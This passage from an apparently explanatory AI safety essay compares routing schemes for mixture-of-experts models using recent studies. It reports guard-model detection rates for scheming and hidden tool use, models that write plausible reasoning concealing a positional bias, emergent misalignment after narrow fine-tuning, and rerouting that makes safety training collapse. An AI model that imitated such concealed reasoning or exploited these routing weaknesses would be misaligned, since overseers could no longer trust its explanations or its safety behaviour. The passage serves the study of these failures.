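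Training on more varied failures helped in some cases. The broad model caught 81.6% of scheming, compared with 58.4% for the six narrow models together, and 40.7% of hidden tool use, compared with 23.5%. The results were almost equal on flattery, and the broad model did worse on jailbreaks, catching 61.2% compared with 68.6%. It caught only 1.9% of insecure code. The comparison is a little unfair to the broad model, because the six narrow models can each raise false alarms on a different 1% of safe conversations. Even so, training on more kinds of failure evidently doesn't guarantee that a guard model will recognise a new one.

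### Wrong lessons from correct data

Goal misgeneralisation also occurs outside games. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists it among the ways that general-purpose AI can acquire goals its developers did not intend, and *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026) deliberately produced it in language models. The models were trained on multiple-choice questions whose correct answer was always option A. Every example was factually and logically correct, but the models learned to favour an answer's position over its content, and they continued to do so on data they had never trained on.

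The same paper describes an earlier experiment in which the answer to every worked example in the prompt was A. Models then wrote reasoning that justified A without mentioning the pattern, and accuracy fell by up to 36%. Someone reading that reasoning would have seen a plausible argument in a familiar format, again with no sign of the error.

Training a model on labels that are always correct leaves a similar ambiguity. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) points out that the model could learn to give either the correct label or the label that the human engineer would give. Both policies do equally well in training. They differ on code that would fool the engineer, where the second gives a wrong answer that the engineer would accept. More data of the same kind could make the model better at both without favouring either.

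In systems of experts, developers usually make each expert by training a model further on narrow data. According to *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026), earlier work found that even harmless fine-tuning data can weaken a model's safety training. Fine-tuning on narrow harmful material, such as bad advice, can make a model misbehave far outside that subject. A legal expert model could therefore become less careful as it gets better at law. Density weighting would then give it the most weight on legal questions, where it is competent but its loss of caution is hardest to notice.

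### Experts trained on harmful answers

*Dialectics of Alignment* (Hashemzadeh, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes SafeMoE, a system that separates competence from safety more sharply than any ordinary collection of experts. It is meant to answer sensitive questions helpfully without giving dangerous details. Good examples of such answers are scarce, and GPT-4 flatly refused about three quarters of the time when the researchers asked it to write some. Harmful answers are plentiful and contain a lot of knowledge about the subject, so the researchers trained the experts on those.

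Each expert is a low-rank adapter trained only on harmful answers from one category, such as cybercrime or economic crime. The researchers then froze the experts and trained a router on 800 safe, informative answers from four categories. For every token at every layer, the router picks two experts and combines their adjustments to the base model.

The base model, Mistral-7B, gave safe answers to 17.4% of harmful requests, which rose to 90.8% with 18 experts and the router. The safe answers' score for informativeness also rose, from 5.6 to 8.1 on a scale of 1 to 10. GPT-4o judged both safety and informativeness, and human annotators agreed with about 98% of its safe ratings. Categories with no safe examples in training improved too, though national security reached only 80.7%.

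Comparisons with other versions show where the safety came from. The table averages the results over the four categories with safe examples.

| System | Safe answers | Informativeness |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 16.1% | 5.4 |
| Mistral-7B fine-tuned on 800 safe answers | 16.0% | 1.7 |
| Mistral-7B fine-tuned on 8,000 safe answers | 74.0% | 6.5 |
| Experts trained on medicine, cybersecurity, finance and mental health | 15.7% | 2.0 |
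| Experts trained to refuse | 99.5% | 5.2 |
| Four experts trained on harmful answers | 83.5% | 7.5 |
| Four experts trained on 8,000 safe answers | 88.2% | 8.2 |

Harmful data was a substitute for scarce safe data, but experts trained on safe answers did slightly better on both measures. The experts in medicine and other fields are the closest match to the proposal that familiarity weighting rests on, because they were trained on ordinary knowledge. Their answers were no safer than the base model's, which is evidence against premise 4. But their answers were also not very informative, which suggests that these experts were not very competent, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of competence on safety.

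Safety also depended on how often the router chose an expert. When Hashemzadeh and colleagues let it choose one for each token and used that expert at every layer, 84% of answers were safe. When it chose one expert from the last token of the prompt and kept it for the whole answer, the output became unsafe. Familiarity routers often work this second way, matching a prompt to one expert. The per-token router used the experts on national security, sexual content and public order across many kinds of request, so it wasn't simply matching topics.

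No one has tried a density router on these experts, but it would probably send a request for help with a cybercrime to the cybercrime expert, because the request most closely resembles that expert's training data. That expert learned only harmful answers, and the more accurately the router measured familiarity, the more weight it would give them. SafeMoE's safe behaviour depends on a router that learned from examples of safe answers, which a density router would not have because it measures only resemblance.

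### Spreading safety behaviour across experts

In large sparse models, by contrast, a few experts are responsible for most of the refusal of harmful requests. This makes safety behaviour fragile, because it depends on the router selecting those experts. Sun, Huang and colleagues (2026) found in *MESA* that general questions used a broad range of experts, while safety-related ones used a narrow set. Fewer than 7% of the experts most used for safety were also among those most used for coding. The router can therefore send a coding request to experts that are good at code but have little to do with safety, which premise 4 does not account for.

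MESA spreads safety behaviour more widely by choosing which experts to retrain. The most heavily used experts have little left to learn about safety, and changing the least used ones damages the model's other abilities. If $f$ is an expert's rank by use, from 0 for the most used to 100 for the least, the cost of choosing it is

$$C(f) = \frac{1}{(f + a)(100 - f)^2},$$

where $a$ is a constant that the designers set to 20 for one model and 10 for another. With $a = 20$, the cost is lowest at $f = 20$. It is 1.3 times as high for the most used expert and 6.4 times as high at $f = 80$. A further term keeps the choice close to the model's original pattern of use. MESA then trains the chosen experts on safe answers, while the router learns to send safety-related inputs towards them and everything else where it went before.

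The next table gives the share of safe responses on WildJailbreak, a set of disguised harmful requests, and accuracy on school mathematics problems.

| Method | DeepSeek-V2-Lite, safety | DeepSeek-V2-Lite, maths | Qwen3-30B-A3B, safety | Qwen3-30B-A3B, maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 43.4% | 56.0% | 75.3% | 96.7% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 77.7% | 16.2% | 95.0% | 65.6% |
| Training only the router | 60.2% | 52.9% | 84.4% | 82.0% |
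| MESA | 90.9% | 66.1% | 97.7% | 96.4% |

MESA made both models much safer without the heavy loss of mathematical ability that ordinary fine-tuning caused. But Qwen's score fell from 54.0% to 49.5% on a hard science exam, and from 75.6% to 69.4% on one of two programming tests.

Training only the router helped much less, and on another safety test it lowered Qwen's score from 88% to 78%. Sun, Huang and colleagues conclude that redirecting inputs isn't enough when the experts lack safety training. This seems to conflict with SafeMoE, where training the router alone made a system of harmful experts mostly safe. But unlike the other experiment, SafeMoE started from a base model that was rarely safe, trained a new router instead of adjusting an existing one, and aimed for safe, informative answers instead of flat refusals.

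Liang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Routing-Aware Safety Alignment for Mixture-of-Experts Models* that ordinary safety training can succeed by sending harmful requests to experts that are already safe, while leaving the unsafe experts as they were. When they restored the original routing, the safety gains collapsed. Replacing such a model's router with one based on familiarity could therefore undo its safety training, even if the experts stayed the same.
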